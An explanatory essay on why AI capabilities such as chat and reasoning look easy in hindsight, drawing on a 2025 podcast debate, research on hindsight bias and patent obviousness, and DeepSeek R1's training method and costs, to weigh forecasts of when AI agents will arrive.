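# Why AI breakthroughs look simple afterwards, and what that means for forecasting AI agents

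## What does it mean to say that a capability looks easy only afterwards?

AI researchers have several times reached a goal that had seemed distant and found, looking back, that the final piece of work was small. For both fluent conversation and step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and code, a developer trained an existing model a little further and got a capability (a kind of task done to a stated standard) that earlier systems lacked. Forecasters disagree about what to conclude. If final pieces of work are usually small, the next capability may be close. But a final piece may be small only because much other work came before it, and then its size is a poor guide to how close the next capability is. The debate has been mostly about agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by acting, seeing the result and acting again.

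In April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil on his podcast about when AI might replace a remote worker. Both guests had worked on forecasting at the research group Epoch AI and were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel disclosed that he had invested in it. He thought the remaining steps might be easy, because chat and reasoning had each taken only about 1% extra computation. Besiroglu answered that such steps look easy only in hindsight.

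### From base model to agent

Following the exchange takes some knowledge of how developers build a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the process in stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through a neural network, adjusting the network along the way. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it is awkward to use. For example, it may well respond to a question with more questions.

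Post-training is the further training that makes a base model useful. In one form, the model imitates worked examples. In another, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes an attempt and the training procedure rewards or penalises the result. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the answer.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by RL, to work through a problem at length before answering. It uses more computing power ("compute") than an ordinary chatbot, both in training and to answer each question. To make an agent, developers give a model a memory, tools such as a web browser, and software called scaffolding that feeds the result of each action back into the model. The word "agent" covers programs of very different ability, from one that looks up train times to one comparable to an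 employee or intern whom one would hire. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the latter comparison in October 2025, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog.

### What Patel and Besiroglu said

According to Patel, ChatGPT came from spending about 1% more compute on post-training a model that pre-training had already made capable. Reasoning seemed to him to follow the same pattern, since it had looked complicated until a small amount of RL produced it. He asked why operating a computer over long stretches should be any different.

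For chat, the figure is roughly right. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second. Training on worked examples took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the RL version took 60, together about 1.8% of the pre-training compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed a range of such techniques and found that the extra training typically used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training. Their estimate for InstructGPT was about 0.31%, which doesn't match the 1.8% above, though both are small.

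Both also leave out human labour. Davidson and colleagues did not estimate it, and OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to produce and judge example answers. Patel's matching figure for reasoning was rougher because it was a guess about training runs that developers mostly keep private.

Besiroglu accepted that reasoning looked easy in 2025, but said that building a reasoning model would have looked insurmountable in 2015. He said the builders would have needed tens of thousands of GPUs, and every tenfold increase in scale would have brought engineering problems that nobody had solved. They would also have needed text on the scale of the internet, tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), because a model has to acquire knowledge before RL can teach it to reason with that knowledge.

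Speed was another obstacle. RL requires the model to produce complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts, which take a long time if the model is slow. A reasoning model that produced a couple of tokens a second would also have been a poor product. So builders in 2015 would have needed more efficient inference (running a trained model), and probably distillation (training a smaller, faster model to imitate a larger one's outputs).

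Hardly anything on this list is specific to reasoning. A team in 2015 could have known the whole idea, which was to reward a language model for correct answers, but would have had no language model good enough for it to work. Besiroglu spoke of "standing on this huge stack of technology" and suggested that the same might be true of agency. In three or five years, whatever made agency possible might look fairly simple, even though the complementary innovations it depended on might have taken years of work.

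Patel accepted Besiroglu's history but rejected his analogy. In 2015, he said, people who wanted to build reasoning might have tried formal proof methods, but there was "no leg to stand on". By 2025 they could start from pre-trained models and use working techniques for scaffolding, post-training and RL. Besiroglu's analogy would hold only if people in the future looked back on those models as people in 2025 looked back on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, when they asked whether it had been the basis of a broader intelligence. Patel asked why one shouldn't suppose instead that language models were the big missing piece and that developers were now just adding to them.

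Erdil replied that one could have said the same of AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. AlphaZero impressed many people by learning its games with no human examples, but the approach didn't work very well when researchers tried it on mathematics and other domains. Besiroglu had similarly argued earlier that anyone could have called AlphaZero a miniature AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that lacked only text and context, but that supplying those wouldn't have been enough.

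The precedent shows that a base can look general and turn out not to be. Whether language models are another such base is a separate question, and Patel had a good point there, because by April 2025 pre-trained language models had already supported conversation, programming and mathematical reasoning, while AlphaZero played only board games.

### The unhobbling view

Patel's question drew on an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), argues that language models gain far more ability in pre-training than they display, because they are "hobbled" in obvious ways. Aschenbrenner asked readers to imagine having to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that came to mind. Most people would fail, but they would do much better with a scratchpad. Chain-of-thought prompting,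 which simply asks the model to work step by step, gave language models that scratchpad. Aschenbrenner estimated that it improved performance on mathematics and reasoning problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would.

He called such fixes "unhobbling", and they included training on human feedback, scaffolding, tools and longer inputs. His best evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's set of agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%. The version OpenAI first released scored 20%, and better post-training, tools and scaffolding raised the score to nearly 40%, all with the same base model.

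Aschenbrenner's forecast extends the list into the future. Models in mid-2024 had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, and went wrong after what he estimated was a few minutes' worth of thought. He expected fairly modest fixes to help a lot. Developers could give the model the background that a new employee absorbs in the first month, let it operate a computer as a person does, and perhaps use "a small amount of RL" to teach it planning and error correction. The last guess did well, as OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, within months.

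Aschenbrenner was less certain than the label suggests. He thought agents would probably need somewhat better base models than GPT-4, and he acknowledged that unhobbling might stall and leave the world with expert chatbots instead of coworkers. He also wrote that some version of the obvious, simple thing eventually works in deep learning, but that getting the details right takes a lot of effort and many failed projects. Besiroglu later relied on the same pattern.

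Aschenbrenner thinks most of the missing ability is already in the base model, and developers have to bring it out. But Besiroglu told Patel that developers "really do need to rethink" how they train the models to get that ability at all.

### Total cost and remaining cost

Adding a map to a phone, for example, is a small job for a programmer if the phone already has GPS, a screen and a data link, and someone else has drawn the maps.

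Apple was in roughly this position with the first iPhone in 2007 (GPS aside). Two engineers put its maps app together in three weeks, according to a New York Times report quoted by Gruber (2012), while Apple hastily struck a deal to use Google's map data. In MacRumors' *Creation of Original iPhone Browser Detailed by Former Apple Engineer* (2014), another former Apple engineer credits a colleague with a working prototype within a week. These are recollections, so the exact timing is uncertain. Building its own maps from the ground up, which Apple released in 2012, was a different kind of job. In an article on the new maps' many deficiencies, Fortune (2012) pointed out that mapping the world is a massive undertaking, and even Google had needed a good five years to catch up with the earlier leader, Mapquest.

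How hard it is to put a map on a phone depends on what the engineers start with. This starting point, the stack S, consists of all the existing hardware, data, trained models, methods and tools that a capability can build on. D(C|S) is the difficulty of reaching capability C from stack S. The remaining difficulty of C is D(C|S_now), measured from the stack that exists on a given date. The total difficulty is D(C|S_then), measured from some early starting point, and it includes building the stack. The mistake Besiroglu had in mind is to work out the remaining difficulty and treat it as the total.

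The two costs are related. One way to reach C from the early stack is to build the later stack first and then take the last step, so

D(C|S_then) ≤ D(S_now|S_then) + D(C|S_now).

The sign is "≤" because the later stack contains much that C doesn't need, and there may be a shorter route to C. The total effort also can't be less than the remaining effort, because engineers can ignore any parts of the stack they don't need. The total therefore lies between the effort of the last step alone and the effort of the last step plus building the whole stack. Anyone who calls reasoning easy without giving a date is assuming that the total is at the bottom of that range.

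For InstructGPT, the last step from GPT-3 took about 65 petaflop/s-days of compute. Without GPT-3, but with the chips, text and methods that produced it, the same route would have taken about 3,705, or 57 times as much. Without those either, compute alone would not have been enough. The last step may not work at all on a weak enough base model. Davidson and colleagues observed that post-training techniques often become effective only when the model is large enough, so a step that takes little compute and succeeds on one model can achieve very little on an earlier one.

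### What the notation does to the argument

A forecaster in April 2025 wanted to know D(agency|S_2025), how much more work agency would take given the stack of 2025. Patel knew how much more work chat took given the stack of 2022, and reasoning given the stack of 2024. Both amounts were small, but both date from the moment when the step worked. The list of easy last steps leaves out the people who tried too early and failed, and it would look much the same whether the wait before each step had been one year or fifteen. The list is therefore some evidence that last steps take little work when they come, but only weak evidence that the next one is due.

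Besiroglu's example also has a gap. Even if D(reasoning|S_2015) was large, D(agency|S_2025) need not be, unless the 2025 stack was as far from agents as the 2015 stack was from reasoning. Patel denied that it was, and we can't settle the question from the history of reasoning. Besiroglu said only that agency "might" prove to have been very difficult. His argument counts against inferring short timelines, but we would need further reasons to expect long ones.

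The two men were also measuring different things. Patel's 1% is a share of compute, while much of what Besiroglu described is calendar time, and a step that uses little compute can still take years. Patel soon made this point himself and moved a good part of the way to Besiroglu's position. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), published that June, he wrote that the RL procedure behind reasoning models seems simple at a high level, yet two years passed between GPT-4 and o1. He expected computer use to be a much harder problem, partly because models have no large body of recorded computer use to pre-train on.

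Much depends on C as well. Erdil thought AI systems would probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but he didn't expect a system that could do literally everything a remote worker does until around 2045. Patel objected that the rest of computer work consists of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil agreed that each piece is simple on its own, but asked how to put them together.

Both sides could find support in how agents behaved that spring. While playing the video game Pokémon Red, Anthropic's model Claude got stuck for 48 hours in a cave called Mount Moon, though it could probably have explained reasonably well how to get out, since there are many walkthroughs online. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then his colleague, discussed this failure in an Epoch AI podcast from March 2025. Barnett added that he had watched Operator, OpenAI's agent for routine computer tasks, repeatedly go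 through the same content on pages, though a language model could presumably have explained how to navigate them.

The unhobbling view is optimistic about agents because it holds that the model already has the knowledge and lacks only the link to action. Patel said the model just had to connect the two, and Erdil replied, "Yeah, but is that easy?" It may take only a little more RL on existing models. Or it may require training data, methods and hardware that nobody has yet, in which case it will look easy only after people have them.

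## Why do solved problems look easier than they were?

People who know how something turned out tend to think they could have predicted it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and Besiroglu's answer to Patel relied partly on it. People who have seen a solution also struggle to imagine not knowing it, and most failed attempts leave little record. Each of these can make a solved problem look easier than it was, and they need different corrections.

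### Knowing the outcome

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a sentence that presented one of four possible endings as fact, so most of them believed something false. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, based on the passage.

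| Ending | Average estimate, no ending given | Average estimate by students told of this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each ending seemed more likely to the students who thought it had happened. The figures in the last column add up to 171%, even though every group read the same passage and only one ending could have happened.

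Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. They also weighed the facts differently. According to the war passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who knew of no ending rated this fact's relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those told of a British victory rated it 5.78 and those told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11.

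Now that reasoning models exist, a reader of old AI papers could easily see an early experiment with RL on language models as a clear sign of what was coming, and see other lines of work that seemed just as promising at the time as irrelevant.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked 80 more students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and the average gap was still 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess how students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8.

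In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three levels of the bias. The first is memory distortion, where people misremember their own earlier prediction ("I said it would happen"). The second is inevitability, the belief that events could hardly have gone otherwise ("It had to happen"). The third is foreseeability, where people believe they could have predicted the event ("I knew it would happen"). Someone who thinks reasoning models were bound to follow from GPT-4 is judging them inevitable, but may admit to not having predicted them.

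The sense that an outcome was inevitable depends mostly on what Roese and Vohs call sensemaking, the search for an explanation that ties events together. The more coherent the explanation, the larger the bias, and even a surprising outcome can come to seem inevitable. This is a particular risk with AI breakthroughs because the explanation is often so short. "Pre-train a large model, then reward it for correct answers" sounds like a complete account of how reasoning models came about, and nothing in it suggests that anything could have gone wrong.

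### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies. On average, knowing the outcome moved people's answers by 0.39 standard deviations (d = 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome rates it as more probable than about 65% of people who don't know it would.

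In *The hindsight bias*, an earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) called the effect small, at r = 0.17. The two results are closer than they look, because a correlation of 0.17 converts to a d of about 0.35 when the two groups are equal in size. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories. Judging how hard an AI capability was to reach is more like judging a case history, so the average effect may be somewhat too high for this purpose.

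Replications of Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found d = 0.60, according to the open-science group FORRT's page on *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. They also repeated a 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff with another 608 people and found d = 0.40, according to FORRT's page on *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Pooling all their comparisons gave only d = 0.12. FORRT lists one more failed replication, but its entry is so similar to the Brazilian one that both may come from the same data.

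Blank and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers judge their own work by asking 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed. As Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, the answers had practically no relation to whether the presenters had registered their plans in advance (r = −0.01). If hindsight bias were common among researchers and registration protected against it, presenters who had registered their plans should have rated their results as less expected. Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is, but the result would look the same if the bias were common and registration didn't help.

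Warnings about hindsight bias don't seem to reduce it. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reaches the same view of warnings but thinks that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might work. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about asking people to consider other explanations for an outcome.

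The bias seems real but modest. It shifts probability estimates by only about ten points, so if people do mistake ten years of work for a small amount of RL, something else must be contributing.

### Knowing the solution

Knowing how a problem was solved probably distorts judgment of its difficulty more than knowing only that it was solved, because seeing the solution changes how the problem feels.

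In a 1996 study by Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby, people who had recently read the solutions to anagrams solved those anagrams faster and then judged that other people would find them easier too. They attributed their ease to the anagrams, though much of it came from having seen the answers.

Economists call a related problem the "curse of knowledge", a term from a 1989 paper by Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber. In their experiment, participants who knew several companies' actual earnings had to estimate what less informed people had predicted. Their estimates leaned towards the actual earnings, even though they could make more money by ignoring what they knew. Trading in a market reduced the error by about half.

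Solutions that took a long search can also look easier than they were. Fischhoff suggested that people who know an outcome may work backwards from it, which hides how events might have gone differently, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turnings that someone starting at the entrance would face.

Suppose a training method depends on six choices with five options each, and only one of the 5^6 = 15,625 combinations works. A team that tries combinations in random order will need 7,813 attempts on average, while a team that reads the right one in a paper needs a single attempt to check it.

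Real researchers don't search at random, and they can often tell when they are getting closer. If the first team could test each choice separately, it would need only about three attempts per choice, or 18 in all. So the search might take 18 attempts or several thousand, depending on whether a partly correct method works better than a wrong one. Nobody can tell from the finished method how many attempts were needed, because it has the same six settings either way.

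Once a method is published, it becomes part of the stack described in the previous section. Someone who judges how hard reasoning is with a description of a working RL procedure at hand is estimating D(C|S) for a stack that already contains the answer. This is a fair estimate of how hard the capability is to copy, but what matters for agents is how hard a capability is to find, since nobody can look up a method that doesn't exist yet.

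### Losing sight of the failures

Even a reader with no psychological bias would underestimate how hard a problem was if the available history included only the successes. Suppose 50 teams each spend a year on a different approach, and one approach works. Only the successful team publishes, and its paper describes one team-year of work, although finding the result took 50. A careful reader relying on that paper would underestimate the effort by a factor of 50.

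Historians have the same problem. Fischhoff quotes R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make an existing order look inevitable by emphasizing the forces that won and pushing those that lost into the background. AI developers occasionally describe what didn't work, as DeepSeek did for its reasoning model R1, but they have little reason to be thorough.

Not every failure should count in full, though. Some of the 49 other teams may have duplicated one another, or tried ideas that a better-informed team would have skipped. And if all 50 worked at the same time, the whole search took only one year. We therefore learn more from the missing failures about the total effort than about how long the search took.

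### Hindsight in patent law

This problem comes up all the time in US patent law. An inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, given the prior art, which is roughly everything already public. Judges and jurors therefore have to estimate how difficult a step was given the prior art at the time, after they have seen the answer.

In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) tested whether knowing a solution makes it seem more obvious. He asked mock jurors about fictitious inventions but told only some of them what the inventions were. Those who weren't told were substantially more likely to judge that a solution would not have been obvious. Mandel found that hindsight distorted these decisions more than it distorts other legal judgments, and that explicitly warning jurors about it didn't eliminate the distortion.

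These experiments are more relevant to the question about AI than Fischhoff's, because participants judged how hard a step was rather than how likely an event was. People might well judge difficulty separately from likelihood. However, Mandel's participants were laypeople, and AI researchers might judge difficulty more accurately in their own field.

Courts have tried two kinds of remedy. One was a rule used by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, that a combination of known parts was obvious only if there had been some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them. The rule was meant largely to keep hindsight out, but critics worried that it let through too many patents on trivial combinations. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), which concerned an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, the Supreme Court rejected a rigid use of the rule and left more room for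 common sense. Mandel objected in *Another Missed Opportunity* (2008) that the Court had recognised the hindsight problem but failed to take it seriously and apparently misunderstood it.

Both sides of the dispute had a point. A court that makes no allowance for hindsight will call difficult inventions obvious, but one that overcorrects will treat a trivial combination as an achievement. An AI forecaster could also overcorrect, by learning that past breakthroughs were harder than they look and concluding that every next step must be hard.

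The other remedy is to look for evidence beyond the judge's own impression. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court gave examples such as whether the invention sold well, whether people had long felt a need for it, and whether others had tried and failed to make it. If capable people wanted an invention and had the same prior art but still didn't come up with it, it probably wasn't obvious, however simple it looks now.

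For AI capabilities, the failure of others may be the most useful item on this list, but what it shows depends on when they failed. If a team failed to build a reasoning model in 2015, when there was no adequate base model, that is evidence of how hard the whole problem was. A failure in 2023, when good base models were available, would be evidence that the last step was hard and would count against Patel's view that it was small.

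### How much of the shift is justified

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that after an event, it is often rational to raise one's estimate of how likely it was. We have treated this as a mistake so far, but Hedden gives two reasons to think otherwise.

Outsiders rarely have all the evidence that people had at the time. If a train derails, the railway's employees had probably seen signs of danger that jurors were never told about. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the derailment is itself a reason to think that the earlier evidence pointed towards a derailment.

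Hedden's second reason applies even to someone who has all the evidence, because it can be hard to tell what evidence supports. He imagines an analyst with data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember which of two formulas is right. One implies that someone exposed to the chemical has a 99.9% chance of cancer, the other 0.1%. If an exposed person turns out to have the cancer, the analyst should become more confident in the first formula, and so more confident that the data had supported predicting cancer all along.

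Some experimental evidence suggests that hindsight bias may be partly a by-product of learning how a domain works. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2025) describes a study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) in which people showed hindsight bias about objects they had judged even when they had learned only the values of other objects in the same domain. The bias appeared alongside better estimates for new objects.

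An example shows how much of a shift can be justified. Suppose an expert in 2015 can't tell whether machine reasoning is an easy problem, with an 80% chance that somebody solves it within ten years, or a hard one, with a 20% chance. She thinks both equally likely, so her overall estimate is 50%. By 2025 somebody has solved it. The probability that it was an easy problem becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

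Her best estimate of what the chance was in 2015 is now 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. She was right to raise it by 18 points from 50%. If she says 90%, the extra 22 points are unjustified hindsight bias.

More generally, if the expert's uncertainty about the chance of success has mean m and variance v, learning of the success should move her estimate from m to m + v/m. If she was sure the chance was 50%, then v = 0 and her estimate shouldn't change, just as rolling a six with a fair die shouldn't make anyone think a six was likely. The less she knew about how hard the problem was, the more she can learn from the outcome.

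By this formula, the shift in the estimates of Fischhoff's students may have been reasonable. Their average estimate of the probability of a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%. That rise would be justified if their uncertainty about the right figure had a standard deviation of about 28 points. This is a lot of uncertainty, but they had read only 150 words about a war they didn't know. Fischhoff acknowledged that the shift could conceivably reflect learning, and that there is no unequivocal way to assign a probability to a unique event.

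A better test compares what people remember with what researchers recorded at the time. Fischhoff describes a study he ran with Ruth Beyth around President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not.

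The forum post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* defends people in this position. It argues that someone who trusts their own judgment but isn't sure what they thought should treat the outcome as evidence of what they thought. That seems right, but people who used this evidence correctly would err in each direction about equally often, and Fischhoff and Beyth's participants erred consistently in one direction. They seem to have trusted their judgment too much, since too many of the events they had called extremely unlikely happened.

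Hedden calls his defence partial. He accepts that people can shift too far, or shift for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. For AI there is a further limit, because we learn afterwards how much work the success took. Suppose the expert finds out that reasoning models needed tens of thousands of GPUs and years of other people's research, and she thinks that much work was four times as likely for a hard problem as for an easy one. Her confidence that the problem was easy then drops from 80% back to 50%, which cancels the whole justified shift. Somebody who hears only that the problem has been solved would stay at 68%.

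### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example. Many people thought that playing it well required real thought, but once computers could do it, they saw it as mere calculation. People who follow AI sometimes also use the term for the way solved problems look easier than they were, which is a different effect.

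The AI effect differs from hindsight bias in that it concerns whether an achievement shows intelligence, rather than how foreseeable or difficult it was. Someone can think a chess program has no intelligence and still know that it took decades to build. People may also have good reason to stop calling the program intelligent if its method turns out to work for chess and little else, as Erdil thought was largely true of AlphaZero.

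Looking back at solved tasks can push forecasts in opposite directions. People who decide that these tasks never needed intelligence will see little progress and may expect capable agents to be far away, while people who decide that the tasks were easy will expect the next one to be easy too.

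## How much of the work behind reasoning models was done before the last step?

Most developers keep the costs of their reasoning models private. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published more than most about its model R1, so we can compare the cost of the last step with the cost of at least part of the earlier work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, the GPU time it took and some of the attempts that failed.

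### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a model it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The researchers applied RL to it without first training it on worked examples of reasoning, and called the result R1-Zero.

In each round, the model received a problem with a known answer, such as a math contest question, and an instruction to write out its reasoning before answering. It made 16 attempts. A program scored each attempt by fixed rules, checking whether the final answer was correct or the code passed a set of tests, and whether the attempt followed the required layout. The score did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. The training procedure then adjusted the model to make attempts that scored above the average of the 16 more likely and the rest less likely.

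How strongly an attempt counts depends on its "advantage". If r_i is the reward of attempt i in a group of G attempts, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Take a group of four in which only the first attempt is correct, and ignore the layout. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If three of the four had been correct, each correct attempt would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a routine one. The full formula also limits how far one update can shift the odds of an attempt, and penalises the model for drifting from a recent version of itself.

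If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about the problem from that group. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all 16 attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^16. R1-Zero scored 15.6% at the start of training on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. With p at 15.6%, about 7% of groups contain no correct attempt. In *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's researchers measured a score of 0.3% on the same contest for Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B. With p at 0.3%, about 95% of groups contain no correct attempt. Real problems vary in difficulty, so these percentages only illustrate the effect, but they suggest why rewarding correct answers would have done little to improve the language models of 2015.

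DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, was a modest change to PPO, which researchers had used since 2017. PPO usually needs a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's settings was at its usual default of 0.95, but nearly caught up when the researchers raised it to 1.0. GRPO made training take less compute and less tuning, but it probably wasn't what made reasoning possible.

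Over 10,400 training updates, the AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with 39.2% for V3 with ordinary post-training. The updates drew on about 5.3 million attempts, which the model produced in about 650 batches. The speed that Besiroglu mentioned to Patel mattered here because, for most of the run, an attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long. At a couple of tokens a second, an attempt of that length takes four and a half hours. If every batch had contained one, generating the attempts would have taken about four months, whereas DeepSeek's whole run took 198 hours.

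R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed English with Chinese and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and built R1 in several stages, with most of the extra work going into making the model usable. It trained the base model on a few thousand cleaned-up examples of R1-Zero's reasoning, applied RL, trained on about 800,000 further examples and applied RL again. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, but it scored 83.3% on a test of following instructions, up from R1-Zero's 46.6%.

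### The ledger

DeepSeek's researchers report the GPU time used for R1 and price it at $2 an hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a 2026 framework for governments, lists DeepSeek's corresponding figures for V3.

| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (512 GPUs, about 198 hours) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 (512 GPUs, about 80 hours) | 41,000 | $82,000 |
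| R1 and R1-Zero together | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| V3, full training | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The last step took 5.3% as much GPU time as V3, or 3.6% if we count only R1-Zero. Patel guessed 1% for reasoning, which was too low by a factor of about four or five, though he was right that the amount was small. The V3 figure also includes a little work after pre-training, so the true percentage is slightly higher. But GPUs usually perform fewer operations per hour when they generate text than when they pre-train a model, so the percentage would probably be lower if measured in operations. Outside estimates can be far off. According to Epoch AI, Erdil had estimated that the RL phase cost around $1 million, more than three times the total that DeepSeek reports.

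DeepSeek's total covers only the runs that produced the finished models and their data. It excludes the preparatory experiments, which the company ran on older A100 chips with a model of about 30 billion parameters, and its trials of RL on models of other sizes. It also excludes salaries, and the paper lists 18 core contributors and more than 100 others. The training problems included 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in programming, many of them originally written for human contestants.

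The V3 figure has similar gaps. DeepSeek warned that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, as quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. The German technology news site heise online's *DeepSeek* says the reported $5.6 million is probably only a small part of the total cost. Interconnects adds that DeepSeek's engineers used many techniques that only three to five other laboratories had used well. Someone with the same money and chips but without those engineers would have trained a worse base model.

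The true ratio could be higher or lower than 5%, because the ledger leaves out some of the work on both R1 and V3. If each GPU-hour listed for R1 required ten more for earlier experiments, and each one listed for V3 required two more, the last step would have used 19% as many GPU-hours as V3. The ledger also starts with V3, so it omits the invention of the chips, the writing of the text and the neural network research that V3 relied on, all of which are part of the total work behind reasoning models.

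### The same method on other base models

DeepSeek had paid for a large base model, but that doesn't show that reasoning needed one. To find out, we have to look at what happened when researchers tried the same approach on weaker models.

DeepSeek's researchers first applied RL to a 7-billion-parameter model and to a 16-billion-parameter one that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As the models' answers grew longer, they tended to become repetitive without becoming more accurate. When the researchers moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, RL brought substantial gains. They concluded that the base model matters a great deal and advised others to start with a sufficiently large one.

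This was not a controlled experiment. The failures date from early in the project, when the researchers may still have been learning to run the method, so some of the later improvement could be due to practice. DeepSeek also made a cleaner comparison. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, another developer's base model, by RL for over 10,000 steps, about as many as R1-Zero, with nearly the same settings. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Most of that 31-point gap presumably comes from the difference in base models.

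DeepSeek then trained the same 32-billion-parameter model by distillation, using the 800,000 examples it had collected for R1 and no RL. The model scored 72.6%. Even a distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%, more than the 32-billion-parameter model had scored with RL. So a small model can learn the skill, but it apparently couldn't find good reasoning on its own, and before R1 existed there was nothing for it to copy.

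Size is not the whole explanation, however, because some small models also learned from RL. DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary post-training. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B improved more, from 24.3% on AIME 2025 as a base model to 55.4% in its finished version. The finished version had also trained on worked examples, so RL doesn't explain the whole gain. But Xiaomi's researchers report that a version trained by RL alone still beat a 32-billion-parameter base model put through RL.

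Xiaomi designed the pre-training of its small model, MiMo, specifically for reasoning. The researchers found that common tools for extracting text from web pages often lost equations and code, so they wrote a new one. The usual quality filters also threw out good pages full of mathematics, so they replaced them with small language models trained to judge quality. In the second of three pre-training stages, mathematics and code made up about 70% of the data. Before any reinforcement learning, MiMo's base model scored 32.9% on AIME 2024, while Qwen2.5-7B, a base model of similar size, scored 10.1%.

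MiMo also took more compute to pre-train than its size suggests. Xiaomi trained it on 25 trillion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3. Training compute is usually estimated at about six operations per token for each parameter in use. That gives roughly 1.1 × 10^24 operations for MiMo and 3.3 × 10^24 for V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. MiMo's pre-training therefore took about a third as much compute as V3's.

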